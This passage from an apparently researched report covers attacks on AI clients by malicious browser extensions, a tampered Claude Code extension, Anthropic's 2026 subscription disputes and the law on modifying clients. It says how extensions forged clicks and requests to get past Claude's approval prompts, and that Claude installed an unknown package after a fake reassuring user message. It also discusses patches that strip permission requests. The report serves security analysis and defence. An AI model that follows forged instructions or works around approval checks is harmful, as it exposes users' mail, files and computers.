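On May 6, Anthropic responded with version 1.0.70, which asked the user to approve more actions. LayerX found that another extension could bypass these approvals, even if the user had chosen to approve each action. Anthropic also limited outside commands to nine fixed tasks, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. A malicious extension could no longer write its own prompt this way, but three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

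Another security company, Manifold Security, then found that an extension could start these tasks with a forged click. In July, The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 and confirmed that the flaw was still there. Under the default setting at the time, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if "Act without asking" was turned on, the task ran silently. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report, saying that an earlier one covered the same underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix".

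The default in the newer version of the side panel is now automatic approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* introduced this setting in August. It works like Claude Code's auto mode and blocks actions that don't match the user's request.

In Anthropic's current test of attacks hidden in web pages and emails, those that reached Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards and never with them. Clubic's *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets* interprets the new check as Anthropic's response to the flaws reported in July, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention other extensions.

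Checking Claude's actions against the user's request may not help much when another extension forges that request. If a hidden instruction makes Claude forward emails when the user asked for draft replies, the check has a mismatch to detect. But if an extension forges a request to read Gmail, Claude does what the request says by reading it. Anthropic reports no test of that case. According to Clubic, purchases and sharing personal data still need the user's explicit permission, so a forged request should have trouble triggering either.

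### From the browser to the computer

Dispatch lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on the computer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension on claude.ai could send tasks too. In his test, Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package but went ahead after a reassuring message that appeared to come from the user. The package only opened the Calculator app, but a hostile one could have stolen files.

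A permission request protects the user from a malicious script only if the script can't approve it. Dispatch's requests appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, so the extension could approve them itself. Claude in Chrome shows its requests in a separate side panel, where another extension's page script can't click them.

Weizman's employer, Forever Security, which sells protection for workplace computers, reports no real attacks. It warns that an extension on someone's home computer could reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, though it hasn't demonstrated this. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Anthropic told the researchers in October that it aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of the month. In early November, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing users still had access.

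Retiring Dispatch may not stop the attack, because Weizman claims that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, also allow it. He hasn't yet published a test of either.

### Updates and code from elsewhere

A user who checks an extension before installing it has checked only that version. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into a product people already trust. Seetharam and colleagues give the example of The Great Suspender, a popular extension whose buyer later added malicious code. Attackers have also tricked developers into giving up their accounts and then published updates under the developers' names. An attack on the security company Cyberhaven and other extension makers affected 2.6 million users, according to Ryu and colleagues.

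Seetharam and colleagues' list of 30 AI extensions includes ten from an investigation of the Cyberhaven attack. Some of those ten may have been legitimate until someone else took control of them.

Google's current rules for Chrome extensions, called Manifest V3, forbid running code downloaded from a server, so all the code has to be in the package that the store reviews. But an extension can still download data that changes what it does after review. The two ad blockers, for example, could add Meta AI to their targets through a remote setting. Because a prompt is text, an extension can also fetch a new one and put it into the message box.

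Userscripts largely bypass the store's review, because a program such as Tampermonkey runs code that the user gets elsewhere. But a 50-line script is short enough to read, and a user who turns off automatic updates keeps the version they read.

Loading a patch for a coding client from a web address, as tweakcc allows, is riskier because the patched program can run commands on the computer. The browser's ban on remote code doesn't apply, and the file at that address may change after the user has read it. It is safer to download the patch, read it and apply the saved copy.

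Official-looking software has the same problem. On October 29, 2026, someone placed tampered versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. They stayed there for about 11 hours and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. These users had installed what appeared to be the normal extension and hadn't chosen a modified one.

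Cursor identified the bad versions as 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS. These versions collected details such as the user's name, public internet address and the email address they use for code changes. They also collected the names of environment variables, settings that often hold passwords and access keys. An attacker can learn from the names alone which services someone uses.

The code also tried to give the attacker lasting access to the machine by opening a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that starts from the victim's computer and lets the attacker in (Arghire, 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*). A mistake in the code made a key step fail unless the user ran Cursor with administrator rights, which few people do. Cursor removed the extension, shut down the marketplace and rebuilt it.

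### What each party can check

**Users** can check their browser's extension list to see which extensions may read or change data on the assistant's site. An ad blocker may need access to most websites, but the browser can often block it from particular ones. Using the assistant in a separate browser profile with no other extensions is simpler and would have kept all the malicious extensions described here away from the chat page. Anthropic also recommends using Claude in Chrome in a separate profile without access to bank or health accounts.

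Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advised users to turn off "Act without asking". In the newer side panel, the equivalent is switching from "Automatically approve" to "Manually approve". People who still have Dispatch can turn it off if they don't need it. Anyone who finds a malicious extension should remove it and then change any passwords they pasted into a chat, since removing the extension doesn't recover data it has already sent.

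**Extension stores** can check whether the data an extension sends matches what its maker disclosed. A reviewer could hold a made-up conversation in ChatGPT and see whether any of the text goes to the maker's server. This test might have caught the ad blockers, whose makers claimed that the Firefox versions collected nothing. The fake assistants changed their behaviour after publication, so one test at publication isn't enough. Stores could repeat it after major updates, a change of owner or a request for more access.

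**Employers** can keep a list of approved extensions and block the rest, in line with Microsoft's advice to audit and restrict extensions. LayerX, which sells monitoring products, recommends monitoring what extensions do on the page. Monitoring could catch a trusted extension that turns malicious, but a short list costs less and leaves less to monitor. Blocking ChatGPT's website doesn't protect an employer's internal assistants, which an extension can also read. Employers can also limit the sites on which Claude in Chrome works, and check whether employees use personal Claude accounts on work computers. Forever Security has seen such accounts, with Dispatch turned on, at its customers' workplaces.

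Providers can check who sent a command instead of trusting everything on their own site. LayerX suggests signed requests and single-use approvals tied to a specific action. Manifold proposes a single line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts. Providers can also keep approval requests off pages that other extensions can change, and notify users when their custom instructions change. Harmful scripts that type into the ordinary message box are much harder to recognise, because helpful scripts do the same thing.

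## How have providers responded, and what else could they do?

The best-documented response is Anthropic's attempt in 2026 to stop subscribers from running Claude through third-party harnesses at the flat monthly price. Anthropic changed its terms several times, and by November it had approved some outside software for use with a subscription. The dispute was mostly about cost, so it is only a partial guide to handling userscripts, patches and malicious extensions, which cause different problems and affect different people.

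### The block in January 2026

On January 9, OpenCode, Cline and several other third-party tools stopped working for people who had signed in with a Claude subscription. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* (2026), a timeline by a developer who uses both Claude Code and OpenCode, records no advance notice. API keys still worked in the same tools, so Anthropic had blocked only the use of flat-fee subscriptions in them.

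Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against harnesses that imitated its own client. According to VentureBeat, he acknowledged that abuse filters had automatically banned some users by mistake. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on January 10 that Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew this error had caused. Neither report gives the number of people affected.

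Shihipar gave technical reasons. Outside harnesses produced unusual traffic and didn't send the telemetry (diagnostic data) that Anthropic gets from Claude Code. This made it harder to trace faults, set rate limits and help users. When an outside harness failed, users often blamed the model.

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". He later accused Anthropic of trying to force developers into Claude Code. The programmer George Hotz predicted that developers would move to other companies' models instead. But a developer known as banteg thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have closed accounts or charged people API prices for past use.

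According to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*, from Engineer's Codex, Anthropic added the restriction to its Claude Code documentation in February and then said that nothing was changing. OpenCode removed its Claude login in March, according to the developer's timeline, after legal demands from Anthropic. The change drew 540 thumbs-down and 18 thumbs-up on GitHub.

### April: extra payment for OpenClaw

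In an April 3 post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Boris Cherny announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering third-party tools such as OpenClaw at noon Pacific time on April 4. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) gives the date as April 5, probably by mistake. Subscribers could still sign in to these tools with their Claude account if they paid for "extra usage" by volume, or they could use an API key instead.

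Anthropic applied the rule to OpenClaw first and planned to extend it to all third-party harnesses. It offered subscribers a credit worth one month's fee, discounts on extra usage, and refunds. The announcement suggests the January block was incomplete, since people were evidently still running OpenClaw on their subscriptions.

Cherny blamed limited capacity and said that Anthropic hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use Claude. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, though someone who ran OpenClaw occasionally would have paid much less.

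Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, said he and the investor Dave Morin had tried to change Anthropic's mind but had won only a week's delay. He accused the company of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source. By then he worked for OpenAI, so he had a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic had released a feature in March that let people send Claude tasks from their phones, so the overlap he complained about was real. But overlap and timing are weak evidence of motive, because demand for such agents would explain both the new feature and the shortage of capacity.

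### May to June: a separate credit, then a pause

On May 13, Anthropic announced a compromise. Each paying subscriber would get a monthly credit for automated use, worth $20 on the Pro plan, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x. The credit would cover third-party harnesses, the Agent SDK and `claude -p`, the command that runs Claude Code without a conversation. Anthropic gave June 15 as the start date in its documentation.

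The new rules distinguished between interactive and automated use of Claude, regardless of who had made the client. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*, typing to Claude Code in a terminal would still count towards the ordinary plan limits. An automated job would use the credit and stop when it ran out, unless the subscriber had agreed to pay for more.

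This line matched the cost problem better than a ban on outside clients did, but it was still inexact. Zed, which makes a code editor, warned users that running Claude Code inside the editor would draw on the credit. Questions that a programmer typed one at a time in Zed would have counted as automated use.

Lydia Hallie of Anthropic stressed that subscribers would pay the same monthly price. Critics replied that they would get less for it, because Anthropic would deduct automated use from the credit at full API rates. The developer Theo Browne put the effective price increase at 25 times. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* described many angry replies, some from people who claimed to be moving to Codex. It also reported that OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

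The change never took effect. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states in an update dated June 15 that the company has "paused" it, and that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps still draw on subscription limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to fit the plan more closely to how people use Claude. The company withdrew only the May plan, and only for the time being, though press accounts called this a reversal.

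The pause's effect on the April rule is less clear. Read literally, the June update puts third-party apps back under the plan limits. But in July, a blogger who signed in to Pi with a Claude account saw a warning that third-party harness use "draws from extra usage", and Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reports that Anthropic did bill the use that way. Perhaps "third-party app" in the June update meant products built on the Agent SDK, not harnesses such as Pi that replace Anthropic's software entirely.

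### The position in November 2026

On October 7, Anthropic reintroduced monthly credits, this time on top of the plan limits. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 for Max 5x, $200 for Max 20x and $20 or $100 for each Team seat, capped at $500 per team. Pro subscribers get no credits. According to Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* (2026), Anthropic renamed the two Max plans Max and Ultra on October 30.

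| Way of using Claude | How the subscriber pays |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactively | Plan limits |
| Agent SDK or `claude -p`, signed in with the plan | Plan limits |
| Unmodified Claude Code inside another company's product | Plan limits, if the subscriber signs in |
| Third-party harness with an API key | API rates, less any monthly credit |
| Third-party harness with a Claude login | Extra usage, according to Pi's warning in July; Anthropic's June update is ambiguous |

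The third row applies to Draftbit (2026), an app-building service that lets customers sign in with a Claude subscription because it runs Claude Code for them. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* allows this if the hosting company doesn't alter the program, but it doesn't permit other developers to offer a Claude login in their own applications. That restriction is hard to reconcile with the April announcement, which told subscribers they could keep using their Claude login in such tools if they paid extra.

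A newer option separates payment from the login. On November 17, Anthropic began testing linked billing, which lets customers pay for Claude use in an outside application from their own Claude Platform account. IT之家's *Claude 关联计费测试上线，第三方应用 AI 消费能“按需结算”* explains that customers can set a monthly spending limit of up to $50 during the test and don't have to give the developer an API key. Business News This Week's *Tessera Integrates Linked Billing with Claude* reports that Tessera adopted it the next day. Linked billing still uses API prices, so it doesn't give heavy users what they asked for in January.

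### Was the restriction about cost, lock-in or safety?

In January, the web developer Mark Jaquith reasonably asked why Anthropic should care which client subscribers used, since their usage limits were the same in all of them. It probably cares because a flat fee depends on most people not reaching their limits. Anthropic writes that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" of its own software.

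Suppose a $200 plan costs Anthropic $400 to serve when a subscriber uses the full allowance. These figures are invented because Anthropic doesn't publish its costs. If the average subscriber uses 30% of the allowance, serving them costs $120 and the plan makes money. A subscriber whose harness runs all night might use 95%, which costs $380. Once about 31 in every 100 subscribers do this, the plan starts losing money, even if nobody has exceeded a limit.

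Inefficient caching can raise the cost further. A server can usually reuse its earlier processing of a conversation only if the beginning of the prompt stays the same. If a harness changes something near the beginning each time, the server may have to process the whole prompt again. Cherny contributed code to improve OpenClaw's caching, which makes it more believable that caching was a real concern and suggests that part of the problem could be fixed without a restriction.

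One Hacker News user estimated that a month of Claude Code can easily consume tokens worth more than $1,000 at API prices. That estimate describes Anthropic's own client, though it is often cited as evidence against third-party harnesses. Heavy automated use is expensive in any harness. The April rule singled out third-party software, while the May plan at least applied the same rule to `claude -p`.

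The complaint about lock-in therefore has some merit even if Anthropic described its costs accurately. When the discount is available only in Claude Code, someone who prefers OpenCode has to pay more for the same model. But outside harnesses could always use the API, so the lock-in was a matter of price. Companies built on Anthropic's models had also been exposed to its decisions before. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude.

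The concern that users will blame the model for a harness's faults is also reasonable. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, the same model did far worse in a harness that discarded its reasoning, and a user would naturally conclude that the model was weak. But Anthropic's own faults in March and April caused the same confusion. The telemetry problem might be easier to solve, because Anthropic could ask approved harnesses to identify themselves and report errors.

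None of these reasons is about preventing harm. Under the April rule, anyone who paid by volume could run OpenClaw with the same model and the same access to their email. Summer Yue's accident could have happened just as easily with an API key.

Anthropic has a security reason to stop other companies from holding subscription logins. An attacker who stole logins from a harness maker could use many people's accounts at once. On October 16, attackers broke into OpenCode Console, which stores users' credentials for several AI providers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reported unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. But OpenCode told affected users to replace their API keys, the method Anthropic recommends for outside tools, so moving users from logins to keys doesn't remove the danger. Linked billing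 with a low spending limit addresses it more directly.

### OpenAI's and Google's policies

OpenAI took the opposite approach. Within days of the January block, OpenCode released a version that accepted ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscriptions through Codex. PiunikaWeb reported that OpenCode had worked with OpenAI on this and that OpenAI publicly endorsed wider support for third-party tools. The developer's timeline also lists OpenHands and RooCode as partners in February. Draftbit's instructions show that at least one outside product still accepted ChatGPT subscriptions in September.

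This was generous to users and a good way to win customers from Anthropic. Anthropic's cost problem may still have been real. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic carried most of OpenClaw's traffic in April and questioned whether OpenAI could keep its prices under similar demand. Steinberger's answer was "We're working on it".

Google appears to have been stricter, but the evidence is thin. According to the developer's timeline, Google restricted the accounts of some AI Ultra subscribers without warning between February 12 and 14 because they had used their login through OpenClaw. The timeline quotes no statement from Google. The case illustrates that permission to alter Gemini CLI's code and prompt doesn't include permission to use a Google subscription in someone else's program, a distinction users could easily miss.

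### Toleration and supported customisation

A provider can leave modifications alone. This requires no enforcement and suits harmless changes, such as a style script with 50 users. But people come to rely on something the provider never promised to keep allowing, as did the programmers who lost their tools on January 9. Heavy automated use may also leave less shared capacity for other subscribers.

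Supported customisation replaces that uncertainty with a documented option. Claude Code's Concise style, an appended instruction and Codex's configurable prompt all let people make changes that would otherwise require a patch. Agreements with harness makers, such as OpenAI's with OpenCode, do the same for whole clients. Supported customisation works badly for people who want something the provider hasn't thought of, like roman01la, who replaced 11 passages. Some official options also remove more than users expect. For example, custom output styles remove the coding instructions.

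OpenCode's quick adoption of ChatGPT logins is good evidence that harness makers will use an approved route when a provider offers one. Whether better settings reduce patching is unknown. A provider that can detect patched clients could find out by counting them before and after it adds a setting.

### Disclosure of instructions and model changes

A provider could publish each version of its prompts with the dates of use, record every change in the product's changelog and name the model that wrote each reply. These disclosures would address the mistrust behind many modifications, and they would have spared users much of the work of investigating ChatGPT's router and Claude's rule against copying games. They would not stop people who deliberately misuse the assistant.

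If the instruction describes how a safeguard detects abuse, disclosing it in full lets attackers plan around the safeguard. The provider can still announce that the safeguard exists, what it does to a reply and how often it makes mistakes. Anthropic came close to this with Fable 5 when it named the replacement model and published an upper limit on how often the switch happens.

The games rule is the best evidence that openness improves the rules themselves. As Constantin reported, developers complained that it covered a whole category of work with no exemption for commissions. Anthropic narrowed the rule within days of users finding it. If the company had announced the rule in advance, it could have heard the same complaint before anyone lost work.

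Users would also benefit from a record of their account's activity. In August, Grant De Swardt, a British consultant, noticed his Claude allowance shrinking while he wasn't using it. Anthropic found that someone had used a stolen session key to connect his account to an outside service, which was processing other people's requests. De Swardt could see only his total use, not which session had caused it or when. A list of sessions with times and token counts would let subscribers spot such misuse themselves. It would also have answered some of the questions about Claude Code's reasoning.

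### Safeguards on the server

Server-side safeguards are the best protection against deliberate misuse, because they work with any client. Usage limits on the server also curb excessive use directly. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a five-hour limit, a weekly limit and the company's right to add other limits. A provider could tighten such limits for its heaviest users, whatever program they use.

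Classifiers sometimes block legitimate work that resembles abuse, such as one developer's anti-cheat code. A server also has little information about what a command will destroy on the user's computer or who else is reading the screen.

Providers can reduce the second problem by running the harness on their own machines. Claude Duet, a proactive assistant that Anthropic opened to a waiting list in October, works in a virtual machine instead of on the user's computer. It asks for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment or deletes anything, and the classifier that protects Claude Code checks its actions. A user can't patch a program that isn't on their computer, so the approval step should be much harder to remove. But users also can't inspect the harness or make it stricter.

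### Client attestation

In a strong form of attestation, the server sends the client a fresh random number. The user's device then uses a protected key to sign that number together with a fingerprint of the running program. The server verifies the signature and checks that the fingerprint matches that of the official release. Phones offer this kind of service to apps, but coding clients run on programmers' laptops and rented servers, which often have nothing as dependable.

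The fingerprint changes if a single word in the program changes. Attestation would therefore reject harmless changes, such as using tweakcc to delete "short and concise", along with dangerous ones, such as removing every permission request. It would also lock out people who patch a client to make it safer, or who use an operating system that the provider doesn't support.

It also misses some of the riskiest behaviour. An official copy of Claude Code still passes with its permission checks switched off, because nobody has altered the program. A browser extension that copies chats runs inside the genuine page, so a check of the provider's page code may not detect it.

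A provider without strong attestation can look for unusual traffic, but this creates false alarms. If 2% of 100,000 subscribers use an outside harness, a test that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,900 harness users and 980 other subscribers. If the provider automatically banned everyone flagged, about a third of the bans would be mistaken. These figures are hypothetical, but Anthropic did ban some users by mistake in January.

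Anthropic hasn't published how its checks work, and there is no public measurement of their accuracy. People kept using OpenClaw on subscriptions until April, which suggests that the checks missed a good deal at first. Pi's July warning suggests a milder use of the same information, with Anthropic charging for requests from an outside harness instead of refusing them. A mistake then leads to a wrong bill, which is easier to correct than a lost account.

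### Separate pricing

Charging for automated use by volume addresses the cost problem and still lets users choose their client. But it is hard to decide what counts as automated, as the Zed case shows. Light users of an outside harness also pay more, although they may cost the provider no more than anyone else.

The developer's timeline estimates that the included $200 credit buys about 13.3 million tokens of Opus 4.7, or $15 per million. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* measured 1.3 million tokens per solved task for another model in Pi. At that rate, the credit would pay for about ten coding tasks a month. Cheaper cached text would make it last longer, perhaps much longer, but someone who runs agents every night would soon use it up.

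Anthropic's experience is evidence that customers accept a credit more easily when it adds to what they already have. The credit proposed in May would have replaced access to the plan limits, and the proposal lasted about a month. The October credit was added on top of those limits, and Anthropic has kept it. Pricing has no effect on safety, since a dangerous command does the same damage whether the user pays by the month or by the token.

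### Warnings and bans

Warnings help people who don't know about a rule or a risk. Anthropic said in January that it would explain its policy on the sign-in screen. This is a sensible place because users see it before they depend on a tool. A mistaken warning harms almost nobody. But frequent warnings stop working, as the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study of permission requests showed, and they do little to stop people who already intend to break the rule.

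A ban can stop a persistent offender, though that person may open another account. Bans are easiest to justify for people who resell access or use stolen accounts. From November 12, Anthropic's usage policy explicitly forbids reselling subscriptions through outside proxies and using stolen payment details, according to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). The company can warn offenders, slow their access, suspend them or close their accounts.

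That range of penalties is useful because the account holder may be innocent. Anthropic suspended De Swardt's account in response to the theft and refunded the unused part of his subscription. The suspension stopped the thief, but it also interrupted De Swardt's projects for clients, including one in which Claude copied order details from emails into an accounting system. For other customers with stolen sessions, Anthropic ended the sessions, revoked the authorisations and deleted stored payment details. If these steps are enough to lock the thief out, the provider should try them before suspending the victim's account.

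### Three cases

The table shows how each response applies to three modifications: a script like Caveman Mode, a patch that stops a coding client from asking permission, and an extension that secretly sends chats to its maker.

| Response | Script that shortens answers | Patch that removes permission requests | Extension that copies chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toleration | Suitable | Reasonable if only the user's own data is at risk | Leaves the user exposed |
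| Supported customisation | Removes most of the need for the script | Provides a documented way to skip requests | No effect |
| Disclosure | Shows whether the provider already asks for brevity | Shows what the patch removes | No effect on the copying |
| Server-side safeguards | Nothing to block | Stop some harmful requests, but little local damage | Little to detect if the extension only reads the page |
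| Client attestation | May not detect it | Detects it, along with harmless patches | May not detect it |
| Separate pricing | Irrelevant | No effect on the risk | Irrelevant |
| Warning | Unnecessary | Useful before the first unapproved command | Useful once someone has identified the extension |
| Account ban | Far too harsh | Too harsh without further misuse | Punishes the victim |

Providers have little reason to act against the style script, which adds a request for shorter answers to every message. The user gets the shorter answers they asked for and can remove the script at any time. A built-in length setting would be better for users and providers because it wouldn't repeat the instruction in each message. If a script uses too many tokens, the ordinary usage limits deal with it.

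How a provider should respond to the permission patch depends on whose data is at risk. Claude Code's official bypass mode does much the same thing, so if Anthropic banned the patch while offering this mode, it would be punishing users for their method rather than for the risk they create. On a computer with customer records, the employer should be able to forbid both. The provider can help by keeping the official mode visible, letting employers disable it, and telling users what a patched client no longer checks.

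The user is the victim of the **chat-copying extension**, and the person responsible may not have an account with the provider. Extension stores and employers can do more than the provider, but a provider can still report an extension and warn its customers. Anthropic began offering business customers security scans of third-party skills and plugins in August, according to its *Release notes*. These scans cover add-ons uploaded to Claude, not browser extensions.

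A single rule would ignore these differences. If Anthropic banned every modification, it would punish people who want shorter answers and still wouldn't reach the maker of the extension. Permitting everything would be fine for the script but would give an employer no say over the patch. Requiring the official client would rule out the patch but probably miss the harmless script and the extension, which is the most serious of the three.

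A provider can set better rules by considering who agreed to the change, who could be harmed by it and whether the provider's servers can detect the harm. The person who agrees to the script is also the one affected by it. The patch may put other people's data at risk without their agreement, and the extension acts against the user who installed it.

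## Do contracts and the law allow users to modify the client?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google permit the changes they offer as settings and prohibit bypassing their protective measures. Most userscripts and patches fall between these two categories. No court appears to have decided a case about a modified AI client, so the contract the user accepted is usually the best guide. A user who breaks it can lose their account even if they have done nothing else unlawful.

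### What the consumer terms prohibit

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on October 8, 2025, and the same version was still online on October 21, 2026, according to *Anthropic consumer terms*, a page from the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) date from January, and the American version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) dates from July. The table also draws on the companies' separate rules for logins.

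| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated access | No automatic or programmatic extraction of data or output | No access by bot, script or other automated means without an API key or explicit permission | No automated access that ignores a site's machine-readable instructions |
| Reverse engineering | Prohibited, unless the law protects it | Prohibited, unless the law protects it | Prohibited as a way to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information, unless the law allows it |
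| Modifying the service or software | Prohibited | No express ban among the prohibited uses | Prohibited |
| Bypassing safeguards | Prohibited, including rate limits and safety measures | Prohibited | Prohibited, along with jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection |
| Subscription login in other software | Available in some partner tools | Other developers may not offer it | Prohibited for the services behind Gemini CLI |

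Users may change a client's official settings. They may also edit the code of Codex and Gemini CLI, because OpenAI and Google accept that an open-source licence can override their general bans on modification. Gemini CLI's Apache 2.0 licence, for example, lets anyone change the program.

It is less clear whether the terms prohibit **browser scripts**. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on access through a "script" could cover jython1415's userscript, which only clicks a button. A more natural reading is that the person is using Claude with the script's help. A script that sends prompts all night with nobody present breaks the rule on either reading. OpenAI's ban on modifying its services is similarly vague, since the chat page is part of the service but a userscript changes only the copy in one person's browser. A script that automatically saves ChatGPT's replies is a much clearer breach, because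 OpenAI specifically prohibits automatically extracting output.

Google bans "prompt injection" as an example of abusing, harming or disrupting its services. A script that adds a request for shorter answers to a prompt does none of those things, although the term might seem to cover any added text.

Patches to closed software break Google's terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also forbid customers to modify software they download from the company, apart from open-source components. Anthropic's consumer terms are less explicit. They prohibit reducing the service to "human-readable form", which could describe how tweakcc unpacks the native version of Claude Code. The phrase fits the old npm release less well, because its prompts were already in a plain text file.

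Anthropic requires companies that host Claude Code for customers to leave it unaltered. It also tells subscribers that they may sign in to the "unmodified" program. It gives no such assurance about a patched copy, but that isn't a ban. A patch that removes permission requests might count as bypassing a protective measure, although Anthropic itself offers a mode that skips those requests.

Google has the plainest rule on **third-party harnesses**. Its *License, Terms of Service, and Privacy Notices* for Gemini CLI names OpenClaw as an example of software that may not use Gemini CLI's login, and warns that doing so can lead to suspension. A reply in the Google forum thread *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account* quotes almost the same rule for Antigravity, another Google coding product. These rules make the reported action against Google subscribers in February more believable.

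Anthropic bars developers from offering a Claude login or storing a customer's session tokens. It is less clear whether a subscriber breaks a rule by signing in to a third-party harness. Anthropic says the login is intended for ordinary use of its own applications, and the ban on automated access could apply to an agent that runs by itself.

OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI lets some partner tools ask to draw on the usage included in a ChatGPT plan, and that the user can limit how much of it they use. Signing in doesn't by itself give a tool this permission. A harness maker outside the partner programme needs some other agreement with OpenAI, such as the one OpenCode reportedly reached over Codex.

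### Contract, copyright and unauthorised access

Suppose a subscriber patches Claude Code and posts the patched program online. A contract claim would depend on whether the subscriber broke a promise to Anthropic, a copyright claim on whether they copied or adapted protected code without permission, and a computer-access claim on whether they entered someone else's computer without authorisation. One of these claims could succeed even if the others fail.

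In the American case hiQ v. LinkedIn, hiQ had collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that this probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But that November, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

A provider can respond to a breach of contract by closing the user's account, without going to court. Copyright law applies even to people who never accepted the provider's terms, and serious violations of unauthorized-access laws can be crimes.

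The law can also limit the contract, which is why all three companies add an exception to their bans on reverse engineering. Under the EU's Software Directive, a lawful user may observe and test a running program to learn how it works, and may decompile it where that is necessary to make other software work with it. A contract can't remove either right, but it isn't clear that either one covers a patch whose only purpose is to make Claude write longer explanations.

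Private arbitration may also keep precedents from developing. OpenAI's American terms require arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions, unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating the account. Either side can still ask a court to stop unauthorised use of the service.

### Two European cases on altering software while it runs

Sony v Datel concerned add-ons that Datel sold for *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge*, a PlayStation Portable racing game. The add-ons gave players unlimited speed boosts and let them steer with a motion sensor (Euronews, 2024). Datel argued that its products did not alter the game's code and changed only the values of variables in the console's working memory, according to Jones Day's *CJEU clarifies copyright protection for software variables* (2024).

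On October 17, 2024, the EU Court of Justice agreed that the Software Directive doesn't let Sony prohibit this. The Directive protects a program's source code and object code, the form the machine runs. It doesn't protect temporary values the program uses, unless someone could reproduce the program from them, according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the case. On July 31, 2025, the German Federal Court of Justice found that Datel had not infringed.

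On the same day, that court ruled in Axel Springer v Eyeo. Springer, a publisher, argues that Eyeo's Adblock Plus infringes copyright in Springer's web pages. The Hamburg appeal court had rejected this claim. TCI Law's *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not* describes how the blocker changes the DOM after the browser has loaded a page, much as a userscript does.

The Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision and ordered a new hearing. IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025) explains that the judges found the Hamburg reasoning unclear and contradictory. The Hamburg court had written that the blocker interfered only with the running of the program, but also that it overwrote some of the program's commands. It had also failed to address Springer's argument about bytecode, the intermediate code that the browser turns into instructions for the processor. If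 bytecode is a protected form of the program, an ad blocker may be altering it.

TCI Law's title therefore overstates the ruling. The court decided that ad blockers might infringe copyright and left the Hamburg court to determine whether this one does. FSFE (2025), which campaigns for free software and supports users' right to block ads, is similarly cautious, saying the rights "can possibly" be infringed.

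Datel's victory most directly helps defend a style script, because the script changes the user's message, which is data and not the provider's code. A script that rearranges the page is closer to Adblock Plus, and the new hearing in Hamburg is about that kind of change. A patch like tweakcc's is harder to defend with either case because it rewrites the stored program instead of temporary values. A court might also have to decide whether a prompt is part of the program or a separate text with its own copyright.

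A third-party harness such as Pi doesn't alter Anthropic's client, so neither case is very relevant to it. Both cases were about copyright, so even a clear win for Eyeo wouldn't stop a provider from closing the account of someone who broke its terms.

### American decisions on access and copying

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database. He was allowed to use the database, so his improper purpose didn't make the search a violation. By the same reasoning, a subscriber doesn't violate the Act just by adding a sentence to a prompt. But the court left open whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier can.

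Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) is a more useful comparison for harness makers. Power ran a website that used people's accounts on several social networks, with their consent, to collect their messages and contacts. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough alone for liability under the Act. But it found that Power's access was unauthorised after Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop, even though Power's users still consented.

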